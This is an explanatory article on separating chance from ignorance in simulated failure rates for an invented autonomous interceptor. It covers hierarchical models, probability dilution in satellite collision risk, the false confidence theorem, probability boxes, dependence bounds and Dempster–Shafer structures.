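# Separating chance from ignorance in simulated failure rates for autonomous weapons

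## What is uncertain in a simulated failure rate?

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. Before a military fields such a weapon, it needs an estimate of how often the weapon will fail. Trials with real hardware are expensive and cover few situations, so much of the estimate comes from simulating thousands of engagements and counting the failures. The resulting failure rate is uncertain because of both chance and ignorance. Engagements differ, so even a perfect simulator could give only a probability of failure, and because real simulators are imperfect, that probability may be wrong. Structural engineers, who can rarely test buildings to collapse, have developed ways to separate these two kinds of uncertainty and report a lowest and a highest failure probability instead of a single figure.

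### An invented interceptor

Suppose an autonomous interceptor guards an airfield against drones. The weapon and all its numbers are invented. The interceptor fails when it fires at something that is not a hostile drone, such as a gull or the airfield's own survey quadcopter. Its failure probability is the chance that one engagement ends in such a failure under stated conditions. The prospective owner has set a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 on this probability. The interceptor failed 20 times in 100,000 simulated runs. It did not fail in any of 30 live trials, which tested the real system in a real environment.

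Twenty in 100,000 is 2 in 10,000, a fifth of the ceiling. A busy official might stop there.

### How a simulation yields a probability

Each run starts by randomly drawing the hour, the wind, the visibility, which objects are in the air and how they move. These conditions form a list of numbers, $x$. The analysts also need a density $f(x)$, which sets how often each combination comes up. The simulator computes what the interceptor would do under $x$ and reduces the outcome to a performance margin, $g(x)$, which measures how far the run stayed from failure. For example, the interceptor's software might score every object for its likeness to a hostile drone and fire at any object whose score reaches a threshold. Then $g(x)$ can be the threshold minus the highest score of any object that is not a hostile drone. A margin of zero or less means the interceptor fired at something other than a hostile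 drone.

The failure probability is the total probability of all conditions that lead to a margin of zero or less. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, a guide for practising engineers, write it as an integral:

$$P_f = \int_{g(x)\le 0} f(x)\,dx$$

Analysts cannot solve this integral on paper when $g$ is a large computer program, so they estimate it. They draw $N$ sets of conditions from $f$, run the simulator on each, and divide the number of runs with $g(x) \le 0$ by $N$. As $N$ grows, this fraction converges to the integral.

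People specify both $f$ and $g$, and the failure probability can be sensitive to their choices. In the simplest case that Li and colleagues work through, a structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength, so the margin is strength minus load. If strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, and both are normally distributed, the failure probability is 2.7 in 1,000. In practice all four inputs are estimates, and raising the mean load from 20 to 22 increases the failure probability to 4.7 in 1,000. Li and colleagues therefore write the result as $P_f(\theta)$, a failure probability that depends on the value of $\theta$, the parameters that nobody knows exactly.

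### Chance and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty is variation from one engagement to the next that remains even with full knowledge of the system. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about fixed facts, such as a parameter's value or a simulator's error, and evidence could reduce it. For example, whether a gull will cross the interceptor's view in the next engagement is an aleatory uncertainty, while not knowing how often the sensor mistakes a gull for a drone is an epistemic one, because that rate is fixed.

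Chance and ignorance often affect the same input. Li and colleagues give the example of wind on a building. The wind varies by chance, but engineers learn its statistics from limited records, so their knowledge of how it varies is imperfect. Gulls likewise arrive by chance, but a person could estimate their average number per hour by counting them.

For the interceptor, the main sources sort as follows.

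| Source | Example | Kind | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and light | Fog or glare in one engagement | Aleatory | Nothing, at a given site and season |
| Behaviour of targets and bystanders | The path of a bird or a drone | Aleatory, if a stable distribution describes it | Nothing, while the distribution holds |
| Unknown parameters | Sensor noise; gulls per hour | Epistemic | Measuring the hardware and the site |
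| Model form | Simulated glare that behaves unlike real glare | Epistemic | Comparison with reality; better physics |
| Numerical error | Time steps too coarse for a fast crossing | Epistemic | Finer steps |
| Finite number of runs | 100,000 draws, where the integral needs infinitely many | Epistemic | More runs |

Some of these entries are debatable. A hostile pilot who studies the interceptor and changes tactics does not follow a stable distribution. The last row is also disputed. By the definitions above, the error from a limited number of runs is epistemic, because the unknown is a fixed number, the failure rate the simulation would settle on, and more runs bring the estimate closer to it. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) calls this error aleatory, presumably because random draws cause it.

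Model-form uncertainty is doubt about whether the simulator's structure, and not only its inputs, matches reality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that $g$ may be uncertain as well as $f$, but confine their methods to $f$. This restriction is easier to accept for a footing under a wall than for an interceptor, where $g$ has to reproduce a sensor, a cluttered sky and recognition software.

### What more runs cannot reveal

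The error from the limited number of runs is easy to calculate, and here it is small. With 20 failures in 100,000 runs, the 95% interval is about 1.2 to 3.1 in 10,000, and even the upper end is less than a third of the ceiling. A hundred times as many runs would make the interval about ten times narrower. For example, 2,000 failures in ten million runs give an interval of 1.9 to 2.1 in 10,000.

All of this concerns the simulator's failure rate. Suppose the simulator's library lacks a type of friendly quadcopter that appears in 1 of every 200 real engagements, and that the interceptor fires at it one time in three. The real failure probability is then about 1.9 in 1,000, nearly twice the ceiling. Since no simulated run contains that quadcopter, the ten million runs would return the same 2 in 10,000 as before, with a narrower interval. The live trials might not reveal the problem either, because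 thirty trials that sampled real conditions faithfully would have about an 86% chance of never including the quadcopter.

*Uncertainty Quantification using Simulation Output* (2023) separates the error caused by too few runs from the error caused by too little real-world data behind the inputs. The 2020 paper on stochastic simulation gives a way to measure how much each contributes, so an analyst can tell whether buying more computing would be worthwhile, as it clearly would not be for the interceptor.

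So testers have to examine the simulator as well as the weapon. Validation means checking how well a simulator represents reality for a stated use. Accreditation is the official decision that a simulator may be used for a stated purpose. Guidance from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, ties that decision to checks "tailored for the specific intended use". The intended use matters because a simulator that reproduces engagements over open sea may be useless for an airfield beside a marsh.

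### Is the distinction real?

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make the distinction depend on the modeller's plans, whereas the definitions above seem to make it a property of the world. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller foresees none. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, retell the argument as a sequence. Whatever remains unknown is epistemic while an investigator is still asking questions and becomes aleatory when the investigator stops. If the investigator later thinks of a new question, some of it becomes epistemic again.

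*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the result of a toss with better than even odds. The interceptor is a more practical example. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 runs took place at dusk, and that 11 of the 20 failures occurred in those runs. An analyst who leaves time of day out of the model gets a single failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and attributes the variation to chance. An analyst who includes it gets 1 in 10,000 for the rest of the day and 11 in 10,000 at dusk, which is over the ceiling (though 11 failures is a thin basis for saying so). The average over all engagements is the same because the runs are the same. But including time of day reduces variation that the first analyst treated as irreducible, and the owner can now switch the interceptor off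 at dusk.

So the boundary between chance and ignorance does depend on the model, and the choice of model can change what people do. Writing about earthquake hazard, the National Academies were troubled that equally valid models would lead to different decisions, and asked whether an analysis needs the split at all. They also gave what seems the better advice, that analysts who do use the split should explain why they chose a particular type of model.

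Machine-learning researchers, who usually write "aleatoric", reopened the question in 2025. Kirchhof and colleagues collected seven schools of thought on what the words mean and showed that some contradict each other even in toy problems. For example, the evidence might leave only two models, one in which an event always happens and one in which it never does. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how far the remaining models disagree would call it maximal, while those who measure it by how many models remain would call it close to zero.

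Their other disagreement, over error caused by the wrong class of model, matters more for a weapon. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error however much data arrives. One school calls this error aleatory because more data cannot remove it within the chosen class of models, while another calls it epistemic because a better class would remove it. A simulator with the wrong structure has the same kind of error, which the first school would count as chance. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty*, argue that methods which claim to separate the two kinds of uncertainty often neglect this component. A small "epistemic" figure from such a method is therefore no evidence that the simulator's structure is right.

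Experimental evidence also counts against the split. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, from a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so both estimates measured practically the same thing. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get both numbers from a trained neural network, but less so for an engineer who decides by hand, before any run, which quantities vary and which are fixed but unknown.

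In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) trace the confusion to the use of two words, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for many different ideas. They show that uncertainty can be divided cleanly into reducible and irreducible parts once someone has specified the loss that measures how bad a wrong decision is, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy that determines how new data arrive. The division may change if the data come from a different source.

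Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this dependence on the data source. In the proof, a hidden switch, set by a fair coin, controls what happens in region B and has no effect in region A. If every observation comes from A, the uncertainty about B stays at one bit no matter how many there are, but a single observation from B removes all of it. If a small share of the data comes from B, the number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. Young concludes that there are three classes of uncertainty: aleatory uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data reduces, and epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data reduces.

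The theorem concerns training data, but it fits the interceptor closely. More runs reduce the error from having a finite number of runs, but not the error from the missing quadcopter, which requires evidence from outside the simulator. Live trials held only at noon would likewise provide little evidence about glare at dusk.

Much of the distinction between chance and ignorance therefore survives, provided that the analyst first fixes the model and says where further evidence could come from. Engineers already work this way. Zhong, Tan and Fu (2026), in *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Aleatory Sensitivities Across Epistemic Space*, state that the boundary depends on how the model is built, and then use it in their calculations. They write each uncertain input as a function of a random number $\xi$ between 0 and 1 and the unknown parameters $\theta$, so that the system's response becomes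 $h(\xi, \theta)$. In a simulator, $\xi$ corresponds to the random seed and $\theta$ to the settings file. Results vary by chance when only the seed changes, while changing the settings changes the failure probability itself.

That formula does not include doubt about $h$. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats this doubt as a separate, "ontological" kind of uncertainty, about whether the model has the right variables and categories. The missing quadcopter is an example. One can still call the doubt epistemic, since evidence could reduce it, but varying seeds and settings will not measure it.

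Epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. This part of the distinction is the least affected by how the terms are defined, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen thought it more important than reducibility. Each engagement has its own gulls and gust of wind, but all of them share the same sensor, with the same unknown flaw. If the simulator models that sensor incorrectly, the error affects every engagement at once, for every interceptor of the same design.

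## Why keep chance and ignorance apart?

An error that affects every engagement alike makes no difference to someone who will see only one. The Bayesian case for reporting a single number starts from this point.

### The case for a single number

Bayesians use probabilities to express degrees of belief, so they assign them to fixed but unknown facts as well as to chance events. Suppose that the analysts of the airfield interceptor do not know whether their simulated sensor behaves like the real one. If it does, the failure probability is 1 in 100,000, and if it does not, the failure probability is 1 in 100. They consider the two cases equally likely. For them, the probability that the next engagement ends in failure is the average of the two, about 1 in 200. When the unknown parameters $\theta$ can take many values, the average becomes an integral:

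$$P_F = \int P_f(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $p(\theta)$ expresses how plausible the analysts find each value.

For one engagement, only this average matters. Another interceptor, with a failure probability known to be exactly 1 in 200, would be just as likely to fail next time. The average also gives the right expected number of failures over a longer period, five per thousand engagements for both interceptors. If every failure does the same harm and the harms add up, an owner who wants to minimise expected harm needs no other number. PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes a related view among risk analysts, that doubt about whether to call an uncertainty aleatory (chance) or epistemic (ignorance) is unimportant if it does not affect what decision-makers learn from a study.

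### What the average hides

Now suppose that the owner buys a fleet of these interceptors, which will go through 1,000 engagements. Someone who knows only the average might treat each engagement as an independent event with a 1 in 200 chance of failure. The chance of no failures at all would then be $0.995^{1000}$, or about 0.7%. But every interceptor has the same sensor, so either the whole fleet has the low failure probability or the whole fleet has the high one. The analysts should work out the chance for each case first and average afterwards:

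$$\tfrac12(1-0.00001)^{1000}+\tfrac12(1-0.01)^{1000}\approx\tfrac12(0.990)+\tfrac12(0.00004)\approx 0.495$$

| | Known to be 1 in 200 | Either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Next engagement fails | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected failures in 1,000 engagements | 5 | 5 |
| No failures in 1,000 engagements | 0.7% | 49.5% |
| Ten or more failures in 1,000 engagements | 3% | 27% |

Even the 49.5% is an average of a 99% chance and a chance of about 1 in 23,000, so the owner faces either near-certain success or near-certain failure. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned about this dependence among random events and illustrated it with one example about systems and another about reliability over time.

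A Bayesian who kept both cases in the calculation would also arrive at 49.5%, so none of this refutes the Bayesians. The mistake is to average first and then treat the result as pure chance.

The average can also mislead an owner who is still deciding. At 1 in 200, it is five times the ceiling of 1 in 1,000, so an official who saw only that number would reject the interceptor. But there is a 50% chance that the interceptor's true failure rate is a hundred times lower than the ceiling, and the owner could investigate this with live trials. After 300 trials without a failure, the probability of the bad case would fall from 50% to less than 5%. If the interceptor were already known to fail once in 200 engagements, the owner would learn nothing new about its failure rate from the same trials.

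### An interval is not a uniform distribution

The equal odds were an assumption. Suppose the analysts know only that the failure probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A uniform distribution, which many people would use because treating every value in the interval as equally likely seems to add nothing, implies a 90% probability that the interceptor exceeds the ceiling. Treating each factor of ten as equally likely sounds just as neutral, but it lowers that probability to 33%. Knowing only the interval does not justify either figure.

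Independent uniform distributions also imply that errors tend to cancel. Suppose ten unknown errors in the simulator could each shift the interceptor's performance margin by anything from −1 to +1. If the analysts know only these intervals, the total shift could be anything from −10 to +10. If they give each error an independent uniform distribution, the total will lie within about 3.6 of zero 95% of the time. The range has shrunk by almost two thirds without any new evidence. And if the errors have a common cause, such as a bad model of glare, they may all shift the margin in the same direction.

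### Satellites that look safer when tracking gets worse

Treating ignorance as chance has caused trouble in satellite operations. When two satellites are due to pass close to each other, NASA analysts compute the probability of a collision and presume a miss unless that probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 (Hejduk and Snow, 2024, *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*). They first estimate the miss distance and direction from tracking data. They then centre a normal distribution on that estimate, with a spread that reflects the tracking error, and compute how much of the distribution lies within the satellites' combined radius.

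Suppose the combined radius $R$ is 10 metres and the tracking data point to a direct hit. If the tracking error has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both directions across the line of approach, the collision probability is

$$P_c = 1-e^{-R^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

If the best estimate is a direct hit, the calculated probability of collision is 39% with a tracking error of 10 metres, 0.5% with an error of 100 metres, and 1 in 20,000 with an error of one kilometre, which is below NASA's threshold. Only the quality of the data differs between these cases. Any other estimate would give an even lower probability, so no tracking result with a one-kilometre error could trigger an alarm.

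Hejduk and Snow point out that the calculated probability of two satellites colliding can be low for two different reasons. Good tracking may show that the satellites will pass far apart, or the tracking may be so poor that they could pass at almost any distance, and only a few of those distances would mean a collision. For a given estimated miss distance, the probability rises with the tracking error until the error is about 0.7 times that distance, and then falls, which engineers call probability dilution.

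The paradox arises because the calculation treats measurement error as if it were movement of the satellites. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with two satellites on a collision course. Firing their thrusters at random will probably make them miss, but adding noise to the measurements does not change their course.

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) simulated two satellites that were narrowly on course to collide. The true miss distance was 1.99, and anything below 2 counted as a collision. They generated 100,000 tracking estimates at each noise level. As the noise increased, the Bayesian calculation gave higher probabilities of a miss. They compared this with a confidence distribution, which looks like a Bayesian result but has to be right as often as its stated confidence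 implies. The confidence distribution wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of the data sets.

The effect matters most when operators use the same calculation repeatedly. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, calculated how often NASA's threshold would catch a real direct hit, given the tracking errors in records from 2021 to 2024. It would catch 71% of such hits for the satellite Terra and only 39% for the Fermi space telescope. For Terra, combining the individual collision probabilities had suggested that manoeuvres would remove 91% of the risk.

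### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson argued in 2019 that the satellite problem is one case of a general fault, and proved what they called the false confidence theorem. Let $\theta_0$ be the true value of an unknown parameter, and let $B_D(A)$ be the probability that a method assigns to a statement $A$ after seeing data $D$. Choose any $\alpha$ and $p$ between 0 and 1. Then there is a false statement $A$, meaning a set of values that excludes $\theta_0$, for which

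$$\Pr\{B_D(A)\ge 1-\alpha\}\ge p$$

For example, some false statement will receive a probability of at least 99.9% from at least 99% of possible data sets.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) spells out another assumption, that the method spreads its probability over the possible values with a density that stays finite. The proof then takes a region around the true value small enough that it almost always receives less than $\alpha$ of the probability. The rest goes to the false statement that the true value lies outside the region.

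A commenter on the LessWrong post compared the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been right to bet that the bullet would land outside that circle. The comparison describes the proof fairly, but false confidence also affects statements that aren't contrived. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) demonstrates it with 1,000 data sets of 25 normally distributed observations. In *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, Martin (2024) concedes that the theorem proves only that afflicted statements exist, and gives a partial account of which ones they are. Roughly, they place the truth outside a convex region, one without dents or holes. "The satellites will miss" is such a statement, because the collision region is a disc.

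A weapon could have the same problem. Suppose the interceptor fires at the survey quadcopter only if two sensor biases both fall within a narrow range. If the analysts start with a wide, flat distribution for the biases and then measure the biases badly, most of the probability will lie outside that range, and the interceptor will look safe because the measurements were poor.

The better Bayesian reply is that a low collision probability is correct when little is known, because most pairs of satellites miss. This works if the prior, meaning the starting probabilities, reflects real frequencies. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian--frequentist via media* (2023) agrees that false confidence does not arise in that case, but finds no such guarantee when the prior is artificial. The usual satellite calculation has an artificial prior. Morris and colleagues show that it implicitly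 treats all miss vectors as equally likely across an infinite plane, which amounts to being certain in advance that there will be no collision. They point out that having no reason to favour one miss vector over another does not make them equally frequent. They tried to estimate a better prior from the Hubble telescope's past encounters, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation. Developers of a new autonomous weapon would probably have even less evidence, since few comparable weapons have records of their simulators' errors.

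Cunen and colleagues attribute the problem to combining a vague prior with a quantity that depends nonlinearly on the unknown parameters, as distance depends on coordinates. Failure probabilities usually depend nonlinearly on a simulator's parameters too, so the same warning applies to them. A low failure probability computed from a vague prior is therefore weak evidence of safety, though this does not make Bayesian calculations useless for weapons.

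The obvious remedies would create much more work for satellite operators. Balch, Martin and Ferson proposed moving a satellite whenever the regions of uncertainty around the two satellites overlap. Hejduk and Snow found that a version of this rule, with regions extending three standard deviations, would flag about 78 events per spacecraft per year at altitudes of 600 to 800 kilometres, where the present threshold flags about one. Dilution could have changed the decision in only about one event per spacecraft per year. They also note that roughly nine in ten of the objects that could destroy a satellite are too small to track, so operators already accept considerable risk that they cannot control. Operators still use the Bayesian number partly because it keeps their workload manageable.

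### Two layers of probability

Hierarchical probability models are a compromise that keeps the Bayesian's probabilities without combining them into one number. The outer layer is a distribution over the unknown parameters $\theta$, and the inner layer describes chance variation once $\theta$ is fixed. A computer draws a value of $\theta$ from the outer layer, then calculates and records the failure probability for that value. Repeating this many times produces a distribution over failure probabilities, which *A Method for Probabilistic Analysis in Structural Dynamics* calls the "epistemic probability of an aleatory probability". For the interceptor with the doubtful sensor, this distribution would have two spikes, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and nothing at 1 in 200.

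Li and colleagues applied the method to a structure under load. They gave each of the four inputs a distribution with a standard deviation one-fifth of its mean and drew a million sets of values. The average failure probability rose from 2.7 to 22 in 1,000, and the middle 95% of the results ranged from about 2 in 100 million to 16 in 100.

Ignorance raised the average here but lowered the collision probability in the satellite case. The structure fails only in unusual conditions, so spreading out the possibilities puts more of them in the failure region. A collision happens only within a small range of relative positions, so when the best estimate is a direct hit, spreading out the possibilities puts more of them outside that range. An analyst therefore cannot assume that averaging over ignorance gives a cautious estimate.

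Li and colleagues then updated the model with five measurements each of strength and load. The loads averaged 31, where the analysts had expected 20, and the strengths were lower than expected. The 95% range for the failure probability became 0.4 to 24 in 100. Li and colleagues describe this range as narrower. The ratio between its two ends did shrink, but the difference between them grew from 16 to 23 percentage points. The measurements mainly ruled out the very low failure probabilities.

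A hierarchical model is preferable to an interval when data or expert knowledge can justify the outer distribution, and when analysts expect further measurements. An interval does not show which of its values are more plausible, and Li and colleagues note that it has no built-in way to incorporate new data. They recommend bounds when information is scarce, since the upper bound is often enough for a safety decision. The number of gulls per hour belongs in the outer layer of the interceptor's model, because someone can count gulls. An interval is better for the difference between simulated and real glare, since there may be no good grounds for assigning probabilities to its size. Analysts can combine the two methods by running the hierarchical model at each value in the glare interval and reporting how the distribution of failure probabilities changes.

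## How does a probability box bound a failure rate?

An interval suits a fixed unknown, such as the error in simulated glare. For an input that also varies by chance, analysts can use a probability box, or p-box, which consists of two curves that enclose the input's unknown cumulative distribution. (A cumulative distribution gives, for every value, the probability that the input does not exceed it.)

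### Two curves instead of one

Suppose the interceptor's firing threshold is a likeness score of 80. The analysts believe the highest score of any harmless object in an engagement follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, but from their airfield recordings they can only place the mean between 45 and 50. They draw one cumulative curve for a mean of 45 and another for a mean of 50, and the true curve lies between the two.

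The curves show that the highest score is 60 or lower in 84% to 93% of engagements. The firing threshold of 80 is 3.5 standard deviations above a mean of 45 but only 3 above a mean of 50, so the failure probability is between 0.23 and 1.35 in 1,000. The owner's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 falls inside that range. The slope of the curves represents chance, and the gap between them represents ignorance. More recordings would narrow the gap but not change the slope.

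Statisticians call the set of all probability distributions consistent with the evidence a credal set. Here it contains every normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean from 45 to 50. The failure bounds are the lowest and highest failure probabilities that these distributions give. General credal sets can be hard to compute with, and Faes, Daub and colleagues, in *Engineering analysis with probability boxes*, favour p-boxes because engineers can construct and draw them easily. Ordinary distributions and plain intervals are both special cases of p-boxes. If analysts know a distribution exactly, the two curves coincide, and if they know only a smallest and a largest value, each curve is a single vertical step at one end of the range.

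### Parametric and distribution-free boxes

The box for the interceptor's scores is parametric, meaning the analysts know the distribution's family and have intervals for its parameters. A distribution-free box contains every cumulative distribution that fits between the two curves. If the analysts keep the same curves but stop assuming normality, the credal set becomes much larger and includes, for example, a distribution in which scores between 60 and 64 never occur. Faes and colleagues acknowledge that distribution-free boxes include some distributions that make little physical sense.

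The larger set does not always widen the failure bounds. The probability of a score of 80 or more depends only on the height of the cumulative curve at 80, so both boxes give the same range for it. But suppose a software bug made the interceptor fire whenever the highest score fell between 60 and 64. The probability of that would be 3.8% to 7.8% under the parametric box and 0 to 13% under the distribution-free box.

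For a parametric box, the failure bounds are the extremes of the failure probability over the set $D$ of allowed parameter values:

$$\underline{P}_f=\min_{\theta\in D}P_f(\theta),\qquad \overline{P}_f=\max_{\theta\in D}P_f(\theta)$$

The analysts run enough simulations to estimate the failure probability for each combination of parameter values they try, and they search for the combinations that give the lowest and highest probabilities.

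A distribution-free box has no parameters to search over. If the inputs are independent, the analysts draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each input and read across from that height to the input's two curves. This gives an interval of values for every input, and the intervals together form a block $B$ of possible conditions. The analysts then find the smallest and largest performance margin $g(x)$ anywhere in the block:

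$$\underline{P}_f=\Pr\left\{\max_{x\in B}g(x)\le 0\right\},\qquad \overline{P}_f=\Pr\left\{\min_{x\in B}g(x)\le 0\right\}$$

A draw counts towards the upper bound if any conditions in the block cause a failure, and towards the lower bound only if all of them do. Both procedures need far more simulator runs than estimating a single failure rate does. They also treat the simulator as correct, so analysts have to widen the range separately to account for simulator error.

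### Strength minus load

Li and colleagues try both kinds of box on their structure that fails when load exceeds strength. With precise inputs, its failure probability is 2.67 in 1,000. They then allow the mean strength to be anywhere from 45 to 55 and the mean load anywhere from 18 to 22, with standard deviations of 9 to 11 for strength and 3 to 5 for load. If both quantities are normal and independent, the failure probability for any choice of parameters is

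$$P_f(\theta)=\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_S-\mu_L}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_L^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of strength ($S$) and load ($L$), and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable.

They report a failure probability between 5.35×10⁻⁵ and 2.76×10⁻² for the parametric box, and between 4.34×10⁻⁵ and 2.97×10⁻² for the distribution-free one. So an uncertainty of 10% in each mean and 10% to 25% in the standard deviations leaves the failure probability uncertain by a factor of about 500. The two boxes give similar ranges, presumably because the edges of the distribution-free box are the outermost normal curves.

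The parametric bounds are easy to check by hand. The structure is safest when its mean strength is highest, its mean load is lowest and both standard deviations are smallest. The fraction in the formula is then $37/\sqrt{90}$, or 3.90, which gives a failure probability of about 4.8×10⁻⁵. When all four parameters are at their opposite limits, the fraction is $23/\sqrt{146}$, or 1.90, and the failure probability is about 2.85×10⁻². The bounds that Li and colleagues report lie slightly inside this range because they are the extremes of a million random samples, which come close to these combinations of limits but almost never match them exactly.

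An upper bound that is 3% too low is harmless here, but the error is in the unsafe direction. With a complicated simulator, nobody knows in advance which combination is worst, and a search that misses it will report an upper bound that is too low. Random noise tends to push the bound too high. If analysts estimate each failure probability from a limited number of runs and keep the largest estimate, they tend to pick one that came out high by luck. Uncertainty for Engineers' *Imprecise probabilistic models of uncertainty* describes this way of computing an upper bound as biased upwards.

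Li and colleagues call their range "too wide for the analysis to be meaningful", and say the same of a second example, a building's footing with failure bounds of 2.8 in 1,000 and 22 in 100. Whether a range is too wide depends on how it will be used. An owner who would accept 5 failures in 100 could approve the first structure on this range, while an owner with a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 could not decide either way. Li and colleagues make a similar allowance for engineers checking an existing structure, but warn that a designer who relied on the upper bound alone might build too cautiously.

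They advise engineers whose range is too wide to check first whether knowing the parameters better would narrow it. If so, a sensitivity analysis can identify the parameters that matter most, and the engineers can collect data on those and update a hierarchical model. The formula allows a simple sensitivity analysis. The table gives the exact failure bounds if engineers learned that one parameter had its central value, while the other three kept their intervals.

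| What engineers learn | Failure bounds, per 1,000 | Upper bound divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.048 to 28.5 | 590 |
| Mean strength is 50 | 0.37 to 10.2 | 28 |
| Mean load is 20 | 0.11 to 19.3 | 170 |
| Standard deviation of strength is 10 | 0.20 to 19.8 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of load is 4 | 0.086 to 24.7 | 290 |

Measuring the mean strength would help most. If it turned out to be 45, the upper bound would stay at 28.5 in 1,000, but the lower bound would rise to 2.2 in 1,000. An owner with a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 would then know that the structure was unacceptable.

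### Where the curves come from

The width of a p-box depends on what analysts know about the input. If they know its mean and variance, Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from the mean, which gives the box's two bounding curves without assuming a shape for the distribution. If they also know the input's smallest and largest possible values, the curves move closer together.

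Analysts with measurements can use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov band, which adds the same margin above and below the cumulative curve of the measurements. For 95% confidence, the margin is about $1.36/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ measurements, or about 25 percentage points for thirty measurements. Because the margin is the same everywhere, the band is a poor tool for rare events. Analysts would need nearly two million measurements to reduce it to 1 in 1,000. Faes and colleagues caution that boxes made from data generally do not give absolute bounds. A 95% band will sometimes miss the true curve, and failure bounds computed from it can then be wrong.

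Several experts may each propose a box. If the analysts are confident only that at least one expert is right, they should take the envelope, which covers all the boxes. If they trust every expert, they can take the overlap. Adding experts never narrows the envelope or widens the overlap, so a narrow range may reflect how much the analysts trusted their experts.

### When safeguards fail together

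Separate boxes for each input don't specify how the inputs vary together. Suppose the interceptor has two safeguards against firing at friendly drones, a radio check and a second camera, and fires at a friendly drone only if both fail. The radio check fails in 1 of 100 encounters with a friendly drone, and the camera fails in 2 of 100. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002.

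Without any knowledge of the dependence, analysts can use only the Fréchet bounds. For two events with probabilities $a$ and $b$,

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

The two safeguards therefore fail together with a probability between 0 and 0.01. The upper bound is fifty times the probability calculated by assuming independent failures. It applies if the radio check fails only when the camera fails too, perhaps because heavy rain disables both. Adding a third safeguard that fails once in 100 encounters would lower the probability under independence to 2 in a million but leave the upper bound at 0.01.

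Dependence matters much less if harm occurs when either safeguard fails. The probability that at least one fails is between 0.02 and 0.03 whatever the dependence, and 0.0298 under independence. So analysts should be most suspicious of an independence assumption when they use it to argue that a backup makes harm less likely.

Partial evidence can lower the upper bound considerably. If testers can show that the camera fails in at most a tenth of the encounters in which the radio check has failed, the bound drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. They could not show this by switching off the radio, because that would not reproduce the rain that disables both safeguards.

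The strength-and-load example also assumes that strength and load are independent. Suppose engineers know that the two are jointly normal and know all four parameters exactly, at their central values, but don't know the correlation. The failure probability could then be anything from about 3 in 10 million to 1.6 in 100. Measured as a ratio, this range is wider than the one all four parameter intervals produced together.

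*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends Fréchet's idea to whole simulations. Its worked example is deciding how many animals to test before admitting an imported herd that may carry a disease. Iskandar divides the probability scale of each of four uncertain inputs into 20 slices, which makes 160,000 combinations, and finds the smallest and largest loss in each. An optimisation then spreads probability over the combinations in the most and least favourable ways consistent with what is known about each input.

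When all inputs were assumed independent, the probability of a loss above 3 million was between 0 and 0.477. Making no assumption about how the disease inputs relate to the test's accuracy raised the upper bound only modestly, to 0.525, probably because the disease inputs were so uncertain that the range was already wide. Allowing any dependence between the test's two measures of accuracy gave an upper bound of 0.475, slightly below the 0.477 for independence. An exact calculation could not lower the bound, because independence is one of the possibilities allowed, so the difference is probably numerical error. Iskandar concludes that independence is a substantive assumption that analysts should defend. The example of the two safeguards supports this more strongly than the herd example does.

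### Probabilities attached to intervals

Sometimes analysts know how often an input falls within certain ranges, but not where in each range it lies. A Dempster–Shafer structure represents this by assigning probability to intervals, which may overlap, instead of to single values. Analysts can get these intervals from coarse instruments or experts.

For example, suppose the airfield has a crude glare meter with a scale of 0 to 100. In 95% of engagements it shows only that the glare was between 0 and 40, in 4.95% that it was between 30 and 70, and in 0.05% that it was between 60 and 100. The interceptor fails whenever the glare is 60 or more. Uncertainty for Engineers gives the two sums that bound the probability of such an event:

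- Belief adds up the probabilities of all intervals that lie entirely within the event. Only the third interval does, so the lower bound is 0.05%.
- Plausibility adds up the probabilities of all intervals that overlap the event at all. The second and third both do, so the upper bound is 5%.

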